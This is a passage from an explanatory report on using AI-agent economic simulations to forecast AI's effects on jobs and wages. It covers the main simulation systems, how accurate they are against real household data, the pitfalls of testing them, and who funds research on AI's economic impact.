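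The same choices affect wages. Suppose a worker who earned $5,000 a month follows Lengnick's rule and accepts 10% less after each month without work. After six months, the worker will take any job that pays at least $2,657. A simulation full of such workers could predict that employment recovers quickly but pay falls sharply. If the workers held out for higher pay instead, it would predict a slower recovery and a smaller fall in pay.

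Jobs and wages depend on employers' hiring as well as workers' choices. If a simulation uses AI agents for workers but has no firms, its designers still have to assume how many jobs are available.

### How lost spending reduces hiring

The example also leaves out the 20 workers' effect on everyone else. People who lose their wages usually spend less. In Lengnick's model, shops would then sell less, their stocks would grow, and those with more than a month's sales in stock would dismiss someone. The displaced insurance workers would be looking for jobs while local employers were cutting back.

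To include this effect, suppose each jobless person has a 30% chance of finding work in a month, minus one percentage point for every jobless person in the group. With 20 people out of work, the chance is 10%, so two find jobs in the first month. With 18 out of work, it rises to 12%, and it keeps rising as more people earn and spend again. After six months, about 7 are still jobless, compared with 2 if the chance had been 30% throughout.

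*The AI Layoff Trap*, an economic model published in March 2026, explains why firms have little reason to prevent this. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $1,000 a month, but the worker's lower spending costs 20 local firms a total of $1,500 in sales, or $75 each. The firm that replaces the worker comes out $925 ahead. If all 20 firms do the same, each saves $1,000 and loses $1,500. In the model, total demand falls in proportion to the share of tasks that firms automate. This happens only if displaced workers cut their spending by more than the people who gain from automation increase theirs. If business owners spent their extra profits at the same local firms, the effect would be much weaker.

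*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) adds that layoffs could affect how the remaining firms use AI. A firm might prefer to keep its staff and use AI to help them produce more, but this is profitable only if enough customers can afford the extra output. Layoffs elsewhere reduce the number of such customers, so expectations of widespread automation could be partly self-fulfilling.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models an economy in which new kinds of work can absorb the people AI displaces, as long as AI improves slowly enough. Above a critical speed, falling pay weakens demand, which reduces profits, and firms respond by automating faster. Labor's share of income then falls to zero unless the government intervenes. This result follows from the model's equations and is not a forecast, since nobody has measured the critical speed in a real economy.

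### From tax experiments to whole economies

The best-known early attempt to use AI in this way was the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues described in *Science Advances* in 2022. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. Simulated workers learned how much to work, while a simulated government learned how to tax them. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the learned tax policies produced higher welfare within the simulation than fixed ones did.

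EconAgent borrowed part of the AI Economist's setup but used a language model instead of trial and error. In its simulation, unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 12%, and inflation stayed within 5% of zero after the third year. Wages rose more slowly when unemployment was high, as economists would expect. In the rule-based models that Li and colleagues tried for comparison, wages rose faster when unemployment was high. Their version of the AI Economist produced unemployment of around 46%, but this was not a fair test of the original because they had changed its workers' goals.

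However, EconAgent is a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs because it has no firms, so nobody in it can lose a job to AI. A person counts as unemployed after deciding not to work that month, and gets a new job offer the next month. Each hour of work also produces the same amount throughout the 20 simulated years. *Shachi* (2025) repeated the simulation with different language models and got different economies, so EconAgent may be inaccurate even about the things it does cover.

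Karten and colleagues returned to taxes. They gave 100 simulated workers skills and personal histories based on American census data. One of them is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. A language model chooses each worker's hours, and pay equals skill multiplied by hours. Another copy of the model, acting as the tax planner, proposes tax rates, waits for the workers to adjust, and revises the rates based on the results.

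In the version with seven tax brackets, the planner's rates scored 93% higher on social welfare than the current American ones. Rates from a conventional search, which tried small changes, scored 114% higher. The social welfare score gives extra weight to people with low incomes, so these percentages do not mean that anyone's income would nearly double. The simulation has no employers and workers' skills never change, so it is suitable for comparing tax policies but not for predicting job displacement.

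Other researchers have simulated the missing parts of the economy. *SimCity* (2025) uses language models for firms, the central bank and the government as well as households. It reproduces familiar economic patterns, but its developers had not fitted it to real data and warn that it "does not constitute a prediction of reality". In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), households run by a language model decide how much to work and spend, while a rule-based firm sets wages and prices. Its purpose is to study how economic experience changes people's opinions, so employment is not the main result.

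*AgentEconomist* (2026) comes closer to simulating a full labor market. Its simulator, AgentEconomy, matches households' skills with firms' job requirements, and wages depend on supply and demand. Households start with profiles drawn from real survey data. Its developers suggest using the simulator to test policies such as AI regulation or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

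### Systems that simulate AI's effect on workers

MIT's Project Iceberg is by far the largest of these efforts. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 151 million American workers in 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties. The model uses the same list of skills for workers and for more than 13,000 AI tools, so that the researchers can compare what people do with what AI can do. They designed it to simulate how AI spreads and how workers respond.

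So far, though, the main published result is a measure of exposure. In computing and technology, where AI use is concentrated, AI can perform skills worth 2.2% of American wages, or about $211 billion. In administrative, financial and professional work, the figure is 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion. Like other exposure scores, this measure does not predict job losses, and Chopra and colleagues left simulations of how firms adopt AI to later work. The early warnings planned under the project's GitLab Foundation grant would need those simulations.

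In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to simulate 1,000 workers in China facing automation over five years. The prompts describe each worker's situation, telling some, for example, that a few colleagues have already lost their jobs to AI. Employed workers reply with one word to choose whether to stay put, change occupation, learn new skills or leave.

Fixed rules then determine how their pay changes. Learning new skills successfully raises it by 21%, a failed attempt lowers it by 5%, and staying in a job highly exposed to AI cuts it by 25%. In the main simulation, the average wage of the top tenth rose from 5.3 times that of the bottom tenth to 7.7 times. The number of people in highly exposed jobs fell from 180 to 1.

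Other language models produced a result in the same direction but of a different size. With DeepSeek-V4, the top tenth ended up earning 9.8 times as much as the bottom tenth. The simulated workers, starting wages and rules were the same, so changing the language model nearly doubled the increase.

It is also unclear how much of the simulated increase comes from AI. Hu and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times with and without AI shocks, and the ratio reached 7.3 on average with them and 6.4 without. If those runs also started at about 5.3, more than half of the increase would have happened without the shocks. When the simulated workers chose at random instead of using a language model, AI made almost no difference. The finding therefore depends heavily on the language model's choices, which researchers would need to compare with those of real workers.

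In the study, AI agents decide whether an unemployed worker looks for a job, but Hu and colleagues set the chance of finding one at 57% within the year. That is about 7% a month, less than the lower rate in the example of the 20 insurance workers. When Hu and colleagues tried values from 45% to 75%, the wage ratio moved only between about 7.7 and 8.4. A forecast of unemployment would change far more. If 20 people looked for work for a year, 11 would still be jobless at 45% and 5 at 75%.

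Hu and colleagues then tested a 3,000-yuan training subsidy for low-paid workers. Successful attempts to learn new skills rose from 1,673 to 1,807. The wage ratio was somewhat lower from the third year on, but a broader measure of inequality did not clearly improve. The model has no firms, so nothing limits how many newly trained workers can get a raise. The researchers describe the results as evidence about mechanisms, not as forecasts for China.

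*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) focuses on hiring instead. AI systems compete with 300 people for jobs at 25 firms, and all of them follow fixed rules. When AI costs 70% of a human wage, its arrival raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points. This effect depends heavily on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. The increase is 7.2 points when the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and 0.3 points when the elasticity is 8.

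More surprisingly, unemployment rises by 9.2 points when AI costs as much as a person. When AI is cheap, firms expand, and some of the new jobs go to people. When it is expensive, firms have less reason to expand, but AI still fills many of the existing openings because it applies every month. When Fofanah stopped firms from adding or cutting positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points.

Whether the simulation lets firms grow changes the result almost sixfold, which is a good reason to include firms. The exact numbers mean little for a real country, because wages in the simulation never change and unemployment is about 32% after AI arrives, most of which would have existed without AI.

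*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) traces where money goes as machines take over more tasks. Its model counts every payment by a household, firm or government as income for someone else. The model is especially relevant to the taxes and public wealth funds that Siddarth and Zaremba want to study. In the model, a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom, sends about an eighth of its output abroad as fees to the AI's owners. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing power largely miss this money, but a tax on AI revenue in the country where customers pay for it does not.

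In a country that owns the AI, such as the United States, the fees stay in the country, and the problem is unequal ownership of the companies that receive them. Wossnig finds that wealth taxes greatly reduce wealth inequality, while an income tax combined with a basic income hardly changes it. But the model assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so lower spending by the jobless cannot cause a slump in the model. It could therefore miss some of the worst outcomes for workers.

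### Which systems let AI improve?

Several of these systems only change a policy or introduce AI once, so the AI in them doesn't improve over time.

| System | What makes the decisions | How wages change | Does AI improve during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent (Li and colleagues) | Language model for households, rules for the rest | Rise when goods are scarce | No |
| LLM Economist (Karten and colleagues) | Language model for workers and tax planner | Hourly pay is fixed | No, only taxes change |
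| AgentEconomy (*AgentEconomist*) | Language model guided by survey data | Supply and demand | Suggested uses are mainly policy tests |
| Project Iceberg (Chopra and colleagues) | Simulated workers and AI tools | No published results | Planned |
| Chinese wage study (Hu and colleagues) | Language model for workers, rules for the labor market | Preset raises and cuts | No, similar shocks repeat each year |
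| AI job applicants (Fofanah) | Rules | Fixed | No, AI arrives once |
| Occupational mobility (del Rio-Chanona and colleagues) | Rules | Not included | Automation spreads over 30 years |
| Post-automation economy (Wossnig) | Rules and equations | Follow what an extra worker adds to output | Automation increases over time |

The systems in which automation grows during a run use rules or equations for people's behavior. Those with language-model agents either keep AI's abilities fixed or have not published results with improving AI. The Foundation's proposal would combine language-model agents with growing automation, so a grantee would probably have to build a new system or substantially extend an existing one.

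A simulation could start with a list of tasks and specify, for each simulated year, which ones AI can do and at what cost. Simulated firms would decide whether to use AI, and workers would decide how to respond. The program would then update sales, prices, wages and vacancies before AI improved again. The designers would also have to allow for new kinds of work, because a model that only removes tasks will almost inevitably predict that jobs disappear.

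Researchers would still have to choose how fast AI improves, because simulating workers doesn't determine that. They could use scenario planning and run the same economy with slow, moderate and fast progress. Speed matters a lot even in the insurance example. Suppose 10% of the jobless find work each month. If AI displaces all 20 workers at once, all 20 are initially out of work, but if it displaces one a month for 20 months, no more than nine are ever out of work at the same time.

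## How accurate are economic simulations built from AI agents?

Nobody appears to have shown that an economy of AI agents can predict employment or wages. Most tests compare the agents with real people, one decision at a time. In these tests, the best language models of 2026 predicted American households' behavior better than assuming that nothing would change, but usually not quite as well as standard statistical software. They also made large errors in predicting whether unemployed people find work and how much of any extra income people spend, both of which matter a lot for forecasting jobs.

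### What a fair test requires

Many simulations have passed only weak tests. *SimCity* checked its results against a list of known economic patterns. Karten and colleagues compared their simulated tax rates with the rates that economic theory recommends. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers check simulated people, includes a study that asked human judges whether a person or an AI had written a text. A simulation could do well on all of these tests and still be wrong about what happens when a policy changes. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title, where a treatment effect is the difference a policy or experiment makes.

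A fair test needs outcomes that the researchers did not use to build the simulation. If they adjust it until it reproduces unemployment in 2008, the match with 2008 proves very little about its accuracy. They should hold back data from another period, such as 2020, and check whether the simulation predicts it.

Holding back data is not enough with a language model, because its training text may cover 2020. The safest solution is to have the model predict events that happened after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends.

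The simulation also has to beat a simple baseline. Employment changes little in most months, so a forecast that merely repeats last month's figure will usually be close. One common score divides the model's total error by the error from assuming no change:

relative error = sum of |prediction − outcome| ÷ sum of |previous value − outcome|

Suppose a household spent $4,000 last quarter and $4,500 this quarter. A baseline that assumes no change is off by $500. A model that predicted $4,300 is off by $200, so its relative error is 200/500, or 0.4. Any relative error below 1 is better than the baseline. A tougher baseline is a statistical model that uses the same information as the AI agents.

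### The Nanyang handout test

A project at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore illustrates how hard these requirements can be to meet. OpenAI the company is funding it through its policy grants. The four researchers will receive $100,000, half in cash and half in credits for OpenAI's models (Koh, 2026, *NTU team’s AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI*, The Straits Times).

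The data come from a South Korean budgeting app with more than a million users, which collects the notifications that banks send after each transaction. Its records from 2023 to 2025 include users' monthly income, how much they spent and at which retailers. To protect users, the data omit names and account numbers and group amounts and times into broad ranges. Each profile must also match at least three, five or ten people, depending on how sensitive the data are.

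AI agents with these profiles then stand in for households. If a government planned to give everyone $100 in vouchers, researchers would use the agents to estimate how much more people would spend, what they would buy, and how a different voucher design would change the result.

The team plans to check the system against South Korea's cash handouts of July and September 2025, which people had to spend at eligible retailers by November. OpenAI also promises a comparison with "established statistical benchmarks" but does not name them. Koh reports that the tool is far more accurate than traditional simulations, without giving any scores. The team has not yet published results that support this claim, and OpenAI expects them in 2027.

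The handouts fall within the period that the app's records cover, and neither Koh nor OpenAI says whether the team leaves those months out when it builds the agents. In a clean test, the researchers would use records only up to June 2025, finalize their prompts, and then predict spending from July to November. They would also need a language model with a training cutoff before July 2025, since a newer one may have been trained on news reports about how people spent the money. Good baselines would be the average response to an earlier handout and a statistical model that uses the same app records.

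The handouts' effect is also hard to measure. Most of the population received them, so there is no obvious group of similar people who got nothing. The September payment also came shortly before Chuseok, a major Korean holiday, so spending might have risen without it. Suppose the app's users normally spend $2,000 a month but would have spent $2,040 that month because of the holiday. If they received $100 and spent $2,060, the handout added $20, but a comparison with a normal month would suggest it added $60. A simulation that predicted $60 would then seem accurate even though its prediction was three times too high.

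The team wants the tool to work for any population by February 2027. Results from one country's handouts cannot show that it does, especially as people who use a budgeting app may manage money differently from everyone else. The project predicts spending, so to predict employment the researchers would also have to work out how many people shops hire when sales rise.

### How closely AI agents match real people

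The most detailed simulations of individuals are in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers and asked it to imitate that person.

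On the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes, the simulations gave the same answer as the real person 72.8% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so the simulations came fairly close to the practical limit. Simulations given only demographic details such as age, race and political views scored 60.4%, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common answer.

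The simulations were less accurate for decisions about money. Participants also played five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fullest simulations, built from two hours of interviews and a set of surveys, were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for every participant gave an error of 0.28, so the interviews and surveys gave no advantage. The simulated players chose the option that earned them the most money more often than real people did. For an economic simulation, these errors matter more than the good results on attitudes.

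Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test with new questions. They built "digital twins" of real people, simulating each person from their answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including how likely they were to apply for a particular job. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for simulations that used only demographics and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers was about 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins perfectly predicted who would answer higher or lower than others. The twins estimated a group's average answer about as accurately as a survey of 10 people.

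Part of the difference may be that Park and colleagues used a newer model and that their interviews often covered topics related to the survey questions. They estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

An economic simulation may predict unemployment and average pay correctly without getting each person right, because these are results for whole groups. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that digital twins, which are AI simulations of specific people, could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while revealing little about which people differed from the average. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of AI agents resembled human groups better than the individual agents resembled individual people. But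 a simulation that gets individuals wrong is risky for policy, because it might correctly predict total spending after a general handout but fail when the government gives money only to laid-off clerks.

Language models have done better at predicting the results of experiments. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues, covers 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how people would respond to different messages, and its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 effects measured in the experiments. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version of the research, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people, including for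 experiments published after the model's training cutoff.

However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley. Such a model could help a government choose the best of several policies but would overstate how much that policy would achieve. Halving every prediction would not reliably correct this, because the size of the error varies. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, even their best simulations typically overestimated effects almost fivefold. Most of this evidence also concerns what people say in surveys. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which language models also predicted the results of economic field experiments, which observe real behavior, but were less accurate on subjects such as gender and ethnicity.

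### Predicting households' work and spending

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to what an economic simulation needs. It uses six American household surveys to create 32 prediction tasks about spending, income, work, expectations and housing. A language model receives a household's demographics, its recent history and the state of the economy, and predicts the household's next survey answer. In 14 tasks, the input also includes a change such as a tax rebate, a job loss or extended unemployment benefits.

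The table shows relative errors for predictions of amounts, such as spending and earnings. Assuming no change scores 1, and lower is better.

| Predictor | Ordinary conditions | After a policy change or shock |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Small open model after extra training (average of 16 predictions) | 0.87 | 1.13 |

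Boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that combines many simple yes-or-no rules, ranked first overall, just ahead of Fable 5.1. But they had an advantage because Huang and colleagues trained them separately for each task on other households' answers, which wouldn't exist for a completely new policy. Fable 5.1 had no special training for the tasks and still reduced the error by about 14% after a policy change or shock. This is the best evidence so far that AI agents could be useful for studying new policies.

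Two of the models' errors would badly distort a simulation of AI's effect on jobs. One task asks people what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. A simulation with the same bias would greatly exaggerate how much a basic income or public dividend raises demand, and so how many jobs it saves.

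The same three models also overestimated how many unemployed people would stay unemployed. They predicted this for 94% to 100% of the unemployed people in one task, but only half were still unemployed a month later. The models identified none of the people who stopped looking for work. Since people who stop looking do not count as unemployed, a simulation that misses them will get the unemployment rate wrong even if it predicts the number of jobs correctly.

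### Answers that are too uniform

AI agents often resemble one another more than real people do. In the study by Park and colleagues, the answers from simulations based on demographics had a standard deviation only 70% as large as that of real people's answers. Adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer for every household on five of the nine HouseholdBench tasks with categories as answers.

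Averages can hide the people in trouble. Suppose 100 laid-off workers have three months of savings on average. If each has exactly three months' worth, nobody runs out in the first two months. If half have enough for one month and half for five, 50 people run out after the first month and may have to take any job they can get. The average is the same, but pay falls sooner in the second case.

One remedy is to ask the model for probabilities instead of a single answer. If it gives an unemployed person a 50% chance of finding work, the program can draw the result at random, and about half of such people will find jobs. EconAgent does something similar when households decide whether to work. This only helps if the probabilities are accurate. On HouseholdBench's probability tasks, which cover people's estimates of things like their own chance of losing a job, no model was more accurate than assuming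 that people would repeat their previous answer.

Another remedy is to train models further on real people's answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies were 36% closer to how people responded. Park and colleagues also reduced most distortions this way, but in the economic games their models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

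Training on surveys can also help models simulate groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a specialized model on questions it had not seen, taken from the same families of surveys as its training data. About 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. But on questions from other families of surveys, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the specialized model.

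Bias is harder to correct when its direction changes. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, part of a Pew Research Center report, that AI respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. But the survey company Verasight found that AI respondents understated these differences in a test on the 2026 Senate elections.

### Outcomes the model may have memorized

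A language model can seem to predict polls that were in its training data. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that AI respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points.

The same three researchers then ran a test whose answers the model could not have memorized. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, they used an OpenAI model to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states, and finalized the predictions five weeks before the election. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulation predicted the winner in nine races and the polls in ten. Verasight sells surveys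 of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but it could not have known the outcomes when it made the predictions. With only 14 races, the difference could be partly luck.

The evidence from HouseholdBench is more reassuring. Huang and colleagues tested the models on survey data released after 16 February 2026, later than most of their training cutoffs, and found no general drop in accuracy. A model would also struggle to memorize one anonymous household's spending, but it could still know the average response to a famous policy, because economists have written extensively about how Americans spent their 2001 tax rebates and 2008 stimulus payments.

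### Sensitivity to prompts and models

The behavior of AI agents can depend on small choices of wording and on the language model used. In 2025, Verasight compared five OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old one, matched real survey answers best, while the newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports errors of 4 to 23 points across models in Verasight's research. The simulated economies in *Shachi* also varied with the language model.

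Companies can also change or withdraw a model without notice, as Bickley points out, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result. A model with downloadable weights solves this, because anyone can keep a copy. But on HouseholdBench, the best model of this kind ranked below seven of the eight proprietary models and predicted amounts no more accurately than assuming no change would.

Researchers can also run the simulation with several models and prompt wordings and publish the full range of results. If simulated unemployment always falls between 5% and 6%, the choice of model and prompt matters little, but if it ranges from 5% to 15%, a single published figure would be misleading. Results that agree may still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share a bias. All three leading models, for example, overestimated how much of a pay rise people would spend.

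### Errors that build up over time

Most tests of AI agents cover a single decision, but an economic simulation uses each month's results as the starting point for the next. HouseholdBench's job-search task suggests how quickly errors could grow. If 20 people lose their jobs and half of those still unemployed leave unemployment each month, 10 are unemployed after one month and 5 after two. A simulation that assumes only 6% leave each month would show about 19 after one month and 18 after two.

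| Months | Really unemployed | Unemployed in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 16.6 |

The error grows from about 9 people after one month to 14 after three. In a full simulation, these extra jobless people would spend less, which could make the error grow further.

Some errors cancel out instead of building up, and market forces can limit others. If simulated households spend too much, for example, prices rise and they can afford less. Researchers can also correct the simulation with new data as they arrive, as weather forecasters do, but no such data exist yet for future years. Errors can also build up in conventional agent-based models.

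Researchers could measure how a simulation's errors grow by starting it from several past dates and comparing its forecasts with what actually happened after one month, six months, a year and two years. No published study appears to have done this for employment using AI agents. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to this method by calibrating its agents on earlier observations and testing them on later ones.

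### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past behavior can be a poor guide to a new policy, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, South Korean households might spend most of a surprise handout. But if the government started paying one every July, some families would spend the money in advance and others would save less during the year, so the payment would have a different effect from the surprise one.

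The critique is a serious problem for forecasts of AI's effects on jobs. Records show how laid-off workers behaved when other employers still wanted their skills. Some held out for a similar job, which was often sensible. If AI were replacing the whole occupation, waiting would make much less sense, and workers might retrain or retire instead.

Supporters of AI agents see this as a reason to use them, because a language model can respond to a new situation while a fixed rule repeats the old behavior. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, make this argument about pensions for Chinese workers without standard employment contracts. Their specialized model outperformed 15 of 17 alternatives at predicting who would enroll. But they tested it on people from the same 2019 survey, not on people facing a later reform, and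 the model's prompts included estimates from a conventional statistical model.

The reply is only partly convincing, since language models also learn from text about the past. HouseholdBench gives it some support because the best models did predict responses to policies and shocks, but these were familiar events such as tax rebates and layoffs. Extra training on ordinary household behavior improved the predictions of the small model in the table, but they were still less accurate than assuming that people would not respond at all.

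### Why an AI-transformed economy is harder to test

A forecast about a cash handout can be checked within months. Governments have paid many handouts before, the payment dates are known, and most of the economy stays the same. A forecast about an economy in which AI can do most work is harder to check, because there is no past example, the timing is unknown, and much of the economy would change, possibly over years. Researchers would also have only one outcome to compare with their forecast. If the forecast failed, they might not know whether the simulated workers had behaved unrealistically or AI had improved at a different speed than assumed.

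Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measuring something that exists now from forecasting something countable that has not happened yet. An election forecast can eventually be checked against the vote count. Some simulations of AI's effects can never be checked against an outcome, because they describe policies that no government adopts. And if a government acts on a forecast of mass unemployment and prevents it, the forecast will look wrong.

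Much of the writing about economies with very capable AI is speculation. Language models are trained on this writing, so the workers they simulate may behave as commentators expect people to behave rather than as people really would. For example, simulated workers may panic if many articles predict that people will.

Researchers can still test parts of the simulation. They can compare simulated job seekers with people who lost their jobs when a factory closed, or simulated firms with real ones that adopted AI early. They could also give a simulation data only up to late 2022 and see whether it predicts the later fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. This test requires an old language model whose training data does not cover that fall. A simulation that fails these tests should not be trusted about the 2030s, and even one that passes could be wrong, because the parts may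 interact differently in a transformed economy.

### What scenario planning can offer

Researchers can use scenario planning to find the conditions under which a policy fails, even if nobody can test a forecast. OpenAI's grant to the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute pays for this kind of planning, but not for simulations with AI agents.

The example of 20 displaced insurance workers shows how this could work. The table gives the largest number who would be jobless at once, depending on how fast AI displaces them and how many of the jobless find work each month.

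| Speed of displacement | 10% find work each month | 30% find work each month |
|---|---|---|
| One a month for 20 months | 9 | 3 |
| Four a month for five months | 16 | 11 |
| All 20 at once | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a local fund can pay benefits to 12 people at a time. It is large enough in the first row and too small in the last, whatever the chance of finding work. In the middle row, it is large enough only if people find work quickly, so better job-search support could prevent a shortfall. If AI displaced everyone at once, the support would help people return to work sooner, but the fund would still need more money at the start. Planners can learn this without deciding how fast AI will improve, and they know to track how quickly AI displaces workers.

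The conclusions still depend on how realistically the agents behave. If simulated households spend 35% of any extra income when real ones would spend 5%, cash payments will look more effective than they are in every scenario, and a government might choose them over a policy that would protect more jobs. Adding more scenarios would not fix this. Researchers would have to compare the agents' spending with that of real households and correct any mismatch before testing policies.

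## Who else funds this research, and how much?

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million pledge and a $200 million fund from the AI company Anthropic appear to be the two largest private commitments devoted to AI's economic effects. Public spending on labor statistics is much larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had $708.5 million for the 2026 fiscal year, so the Foundation's pledge would fund the agency for about four months.

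### Anthropic's fund for testing policies

Anthropic announced its Economic Futures Research Fund on 10 June 2026, two weeks after the Foundation's pledge. At first it gave few details, saying only that the initial $200 million would pay for research trials and "program evaluation" of promising public policies (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). At the same time, it announced a separate $150 million fellowship program for early-career professionals.

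Six weeks later, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) set out five priorities: how employers bring AI into the workplace, help for people changing jobs, income support for displaced workers, ways to give workers a stake in AI's growth, and public investment, including paid jobs in schools and libraries. Most of this work would test policies, so it overlaps more with the Foundation's plans to support workers and share gains than with its plans to improve statistics.

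One suggested project is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected training programs to see whether they still work on a large scale. A program that trains 200 people a year may succeed because local employers have 200 suitable vacancies. If it trained 20,000, many graduates might compete for the same jobs, which a small trial could not show.

Anthropic wants to test long-lasting income payments that people could live on. Paying 500 people $1,500 a month for three years would cost $27 million, before paying research staff. Anthropic expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million, so $200 million would cover roughly 7 to 40 projects.

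The fund will not directly support projects below $1 million. Anthropic's Economic Futures program previously offered research awards of $10,000 to $50,000, but the company found it hard to manage many small grants. Applicants to the new fund must be universities, research institutes or nonprofits that have run large field experiments. An economist who needs $40,000 for a data project would have to look elsewhere, for example to the Economic Research Exchange, which is run by OpenAI the company, not the Foundation.

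Anthropic appears to run the fund itself. Its in-house economics team lists funding outside research among its tasks on the company's *Economics* page, so that team probably has a large part in choosing grants. Anthropic does not appear to have named a director, a selection panel or any grantees for the fund. On 24 November, its *Economic Futures* page listed the five priorities but no recipients.

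### Foundations and other companies

Other private funders either give much smaller sums or fund research on work as one of several interests. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, awarded more than $3 million to 19 field studies of AI and jobs in January 2026, up to $200,000 each. In one, researchers will run a randomized trial of customized AI tools at large East African banks and measure employees' productivity. Another, led by Daniel Björkegren, who is also in the OpenAI Exchange cohort, examines whether AI tools can help train pharmacists where doctors are scarce.

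These studies can show what happens inside a workplace that adopts AI, but not what happens to people who never get hired there. Schmidt Sciences' next round may address that gap more directly, since its *Advancing quantitative social science research* lists worker displacement and adjustment as a topic for 2026.

Humanity AI, a coalition of American funders, has a larger budget but a much wider purpose. MacArthur Foundation's *10 million to advance AI by and for people* puts the coalition's planned spending at more than $500 million over five years, across the arts, labor, democracy, education and security. The funders have not promised to divide the money equally, but if they did, labor would get about $20 million a year. Some of that would go to advocacy. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes recipients that, among other things, protect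 workers' rights and strengthen journalism, and these groups may produce no employment data.

| Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Initial $250 million | Economic research, support for workers, new ways to share AI's gains |
| Anthropic | Initial $200 million | Trials and evaluations of policies |
| Humanity AI | More than $500 million over five years | Five fields, one of which is labor |
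| Schmidt Sciences | More than $3 million | 19 field studies of AI at work |
| BLS (public) | $708.5 million in fiscal 2026 | Official statistics on jobs, pay, prices and productivity |

Two other programs support individual researchers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Equitable Growth announces funding for research on the impact of AI* names 12 scholars working on five projects, including studies of how American firms use generative AI and how AI affects workers' bargaining power. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* introduces a 2026 group of academics who will study how the companies most advanced in using AI are changing work.

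### The condition of the BLS

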